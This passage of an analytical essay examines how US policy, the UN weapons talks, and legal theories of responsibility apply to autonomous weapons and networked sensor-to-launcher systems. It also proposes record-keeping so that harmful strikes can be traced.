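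Article 36 of the protocol offers a way to catch such problems earlier. States party to the treaty must check whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers could treat targeting software as part of a means of warfare and examine what its display leaves out, which a review of the missile alone would miss.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". American diplomats told United Nations talks in 2018 that the word is deliberately flexible, and that the right level can differ between weapons, operations and even functions of one weapon. This flexibility makes sense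 for a force that operates both ship defences and rifles, but it gives outsiders little basis for checking whether a weapon complies.

Other parts of the directive are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls easily and switch its functions on and off. Engineers must retest it after significant changes, including those that come from machine learning.

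An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 text exempts four groups from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people.
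- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects. The Pentagon added this group in 2023.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Exempt weapons must still pass a legal review and testing.

The directive has no specific rule for a weapon that gets its data from separate sensors and software. But the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with all the related equipment needed to operate, which could include those sensors and software. Suppose an American unit ran the microphones, server and launcher at the power station described earlier. If an officer selected each target, the system would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If it launched automatically but she could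 cancel the launch, it would be operator-supervised, and perhaps exempt as the defence of a staffed site. If nobody monitored it, it would need the full review.

However, someone has to notice that the parts have become one weapon, and a Pentagon memo of September 28, 2026 on counter-drone equipment may make that less likely. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need, while non-weapon equipment, such as a passive sensor, will avoid extensive review. Officials must also reuse documents from an earlier approval of the same component, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

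A quick review is reasonable for a microphone by itself, but not for one connected to a launcher. The memo calls for a new safety review when a material change creates new risk, and removing an officer from the process should count as such a change. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

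### The 90-day deadline

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which ended on September 3. The memorandum was part of a wider push for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

The public record does not show whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The January 2023 directive is still the latest publicly known version, so it is the one to use. An unpublished revision is possible, since the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The counter-drone memo doesn't settle the question, because the department said the memo left existing rules on the use of such equipment unchanged.

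### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how a military uses its product. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, provided tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. According to NDTV, the two fell out because Anthropic insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force.

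The Pentagon says publicly that people already make that decision. If so, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree less about current practice than about who may change it. Anthropic argues that a developer knows how its model fails and can refuse a use before anyone is hurt. The case for the Pentagon is that commanders have lawful authority, and elected leaders and courts can hold them to account for the limits they set, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Officers also need to know what a supplier forbids before a battle begins.

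A supplier's limits on use cover only its own product, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with looser terms, so they are a poor substitute for a law. But a company that publishes its model's error rates and refuses to sell it for some uses gives legislators information they might not otherwise get.

### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, a group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising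 a draft during the talks.

For much of that time, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists questions the chair asked about the phrase in 2025. One was whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target. If so, the colonel may comply by setting good limits at midnight; otherwise, she has to take part in each decision to fire.

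The phrase changed several times. By July 2026 the draft required "human judgement and control", and in the final session this became "control and human judgment". A reader might think the new order allows control by a computer, because "human" could now describe only "judgment". Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy later described this control as direct or indirect, which suggests that setting limits in advance can count as control.

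Negotiators also argued over whether to require that a weapon's effects be traceable, which would help investigators. In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the chair had deleted a demand for these effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The July draft again included requirements of this kind, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In September, the chair summarised the adopted text and said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects, but he didn't mention tracing them. His summary was brief, so the omission does not prove that negotiators removed the requirement.

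The group adopted its report on September 4. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement by 128 countries before the text was public. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's definition of the weapons and its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but accused Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening the text.

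### What governments and the Red Cross want

At the September meeting, the United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on control and judgment. It wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, and did not call for a treaty.

Russia's delegate said that existing law already applies fully and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. China spoke briefly in favour of developing rules within the convention and of a next step acceptable to everyone, and took no position on a binding treaty.

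Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. It argued that another round of discussion would not resolve what the experts had left open. South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but would accept one combined with political commitments. Panama proposed limiting the group's meetings to five days if states would not negotiate. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority (70) of the convention's 128 members.

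A majority is not enough under the consensus rule. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text creates no new legal duties and should not become a step towards a treaty. It also rejected any reading that would require constant, direct human control.

The Red Cross wants two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. A network that distinguished soldiers from unarmed people and aimed a gun at the soldiers would violate this ban. The second would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying troops in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may carry only civilians, and an autonomous weapon might not detect the change. The gun at the eastern approach could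 meet both conditions if its software reliably distinguished tanks from ambulances and tractors.

### The November 2026 review conference

At a five-day meeting in Geneva in November 2026, the convention's members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and the conference did not order negotiations on one.

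The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed to a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee had approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere by majority vote, as they did for antipersonnel mines. Such a treaty would apply only to countries that joined, and those with the most advanced weapons might stay out. South Africa itself warned against moving the talks because it feared deeper divisions.

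### Whether the UN text covers sensor networks

The group's definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers intended. The chair recorded this understanding before the group adopted the text. The definition covers a system if people name only a category and the system chooses targets within it, but not if people have determined the particular target or group, such as one formation of tanks. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction between selecting a specific group and selecting a whole class.

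In the United Nations transcript of the debate, one delegation objected to extra words about "the moment of engagement", arguing that the important question is who determines the target, not exactly when the attack follows. That test is hard to apply when drones have to search for a formation that has scattered.

Early drafts described an "integrated combination" of weapons and technical components. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) warned that this could imply a single physical unit, although such a weapon's functions may be spread out. The chair later added "functionally", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Under that wording, the microphones, server and launcher at the power station would count as one weapon even if they were kilometres apart.

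A network that only reports would fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because it cannot engage a target. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve would also fall outside it. The existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to attacks that use these systems, and CCW GGE LAWS (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, restates those duties for autonomous weapons. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would add no rules for a strike like the one on the school in Minab if people chose the target.

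The word "capable" is hard to apply when a technician could connect the server to the launcher by changing one setting, because the pair may already be capable of attacking without a person. France and the United States both listed reviews of modified weapons among the subjects that still need work. Such reviews are probably the most important of these subjects for sensor networks, because their owners change the parts so often.

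### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

Even clear rules don't settle who should answer when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight a war in a way that leaves nobody who can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. The designers cannot fairly be blamed if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it learns and then acts in ways they could not predict.
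3. The commander cannot fairly be blamed, because her orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The weapon cannot be blamed, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them with child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

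He had in mind machines that learn from experience and act for reasons of their own, so his argument applies to far fewer weapons than the Pentagon's definition does. It doesn't apply to the gun at the eastern approach, which has no aims and checks four conditions that people wrote.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. An artillery officer cannot determine where each shell will land, but she is still responsible if she fires where the normal spread of shells will probably hit a village. Sparrow accepts that commanders can be held responsible for the risk of using an inaccurate weapon, but thinks this becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own choices.

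Whether blame is fair, though, depends largely on what the commander could foresee. Suppose the colonel knows that one in 20 vehicles that pass the gun's check is not armoured. If the gun fires on 20 vehicles and the errors are independent, the chance that it hits at least one unarmoured vehicle is 64 percent. She cannot know which one, but she accepted the risk and can answer for that decision. Sparrow's argument becomes persuasive again if the error comes from something that neither she nor any competent tester could have expected.

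Campaigners tend to accept his first premise and draw a practical conclusion from it. Stop Killer Robots told the UN talks in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. It welcomed measures that help users understand how a system functions, which would make it fairer to blame those users.

### Command responsibility, negligence and state responsibility

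Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't fit machines exactly, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine has no criminal intent. But if a commander keeps using an autonomous gun after reports that it shoots at ambulances, a court could judge her directly for that decision.

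Honest mistakes are harder to punish than deliberate attacks. In 2015, American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in an attack in which people made every decision. The military disciplined 16 people, but none faced criminal charges because investigators found that the attack was unintentional. The gap in criminal punishment therefore exists even without autonomous weapons, although machines may widen it by substituting statistical errors for human decisions that a court could examine.

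Negligence is a broader kind of fault because it requires only a failure to take reasonable care. In many cases, it provides a reply to Sparrow's second premise. An engineer who never tested a classifier on tractors before selling it for use on farmland can be at fault even though she could not predict which tractor it would mistake for a tank. Telling the buyer that "errors may occur" would disclose little about that risk.

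People harmed by a military sensor network would struggle to win damages in American courts. The courts protect a military contractor from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The US government has also kept its immunity from claims that arise from combat in wartime, and the officials who approved the specifications cannot be sued for damages.

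A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and it owes compensation for violations even if no individual committed a crime. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states also pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Such liability would give governments a financial reason to buy safer weapons.

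But it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to be held responsible. States also rarely pay willingly. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, nearly eight years after the shootdown and without admitting legal liability.

Each reply covers some cases, with command responsibility covering reckless commanders, negligence covering careless engineers and officials, and state responsibility allowing victims to be compensated when neither applies. Sparrow has shown that autonomous weapons make fault harder to trace, but not that fault disappears. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control.

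### One wrong shot with many contributors

At the power station, the launcher fired on a lost pilot's light aircraft after the server labelled it an attack drone. The officer is the obvious person to blame because she switched the system on, but others may share the fault. The table lists them and what an investigator would need to find out.

| Who | Possible fault | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
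| Microphone supplier | Faulty clocks made the server calculate the wrong position | Original sound recordings, with each node's time stamps |
| Classifier's developer | Trained the software without light aircraft | List of training recordings, and test results for each type of aircraft |
| Contractor who joined the parts | Removed the officer's approval without a new review | History of the settings, with the names of those who approved changes |
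| Officer on duty | Set limits too wide, or ignored earlier false labels | Her order, the limits in force, and the alerts and warnings she received |
| Airspace staff | Did not tell civilian pilots about the closure | The notice, and the time they sent it |

Several of these faults may each be necessary for the same death. The pilot might have lived if the developer had included light aircraft or if the staff had warned him. It would then be reasonable to blame both the developer and the staff, in proportion to what each could have known and done. Dividing the blame equally among five parties would be as arbitrary as blaming only the officer.

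Causation is harder to establish when nodes report as a group. Suppose a group reports a target when at least three of its five microphones agree, and a false report leads to a fatal shot. If exactly three microphones report falsely, each false report was necessary for the shot. If all five do, the group would still have reported the target with any one of them removed, so each supplier can truthfully say that its own microphone made no difference. An investigator who asked only whether removing one node would have prevented the death would then find no cause. The investigator should also ask whether each node contributed to a set of reports that was enough to trigger the shot.

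### Records for tracing harm

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the machines did and what people knew. The log should record when each sensor took its reading, the software version and thresholds used to process it, which reports the fusion software combined, and which limits applied. It should also include the display as the officer saw it, how long she looked at it, and every attempt to approve or stop the shot.

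Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required some of this for software built with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. Developers also remain fully accountable for code that AI wrote. These records could help show why a classifier mistook an aircraft for a drone, but they would not show what the officer saw that night.

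Storage limits how much data a battery-powered network can keep. A node that takes 4,960 two-byte samples a second produces about 860 megabytes a day, and a thousand nodes produce 860 gigabytes. If each node kept only the minute around its own alerts, the network described earlier, with 1,449 alerts a day, would store less than one gigabyte a day. But that record would leave out the sensors that raised no alert, and one of them may have failed to detect the civilians.

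A practical compromise is for each node to keep the last day of readings on its own memory card, overwriting the oldest. After a harmful shot, all nearby nodes could be ordered to stop overwriting. This uses little radio time, but an explosion may destroy the nearest node and its readings, and an enemy who captures a node may learn what it could detect. The network should therefore send a short signed summary of each decision to a store elsewhere.

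The commander, the contractors and the staff who run the network should not be able to edit that store, because any of them may be at fault. Someone outside the chain of command also needs the right to read it. Otherwise, the organisation under investigation decides which parts of the record others see.
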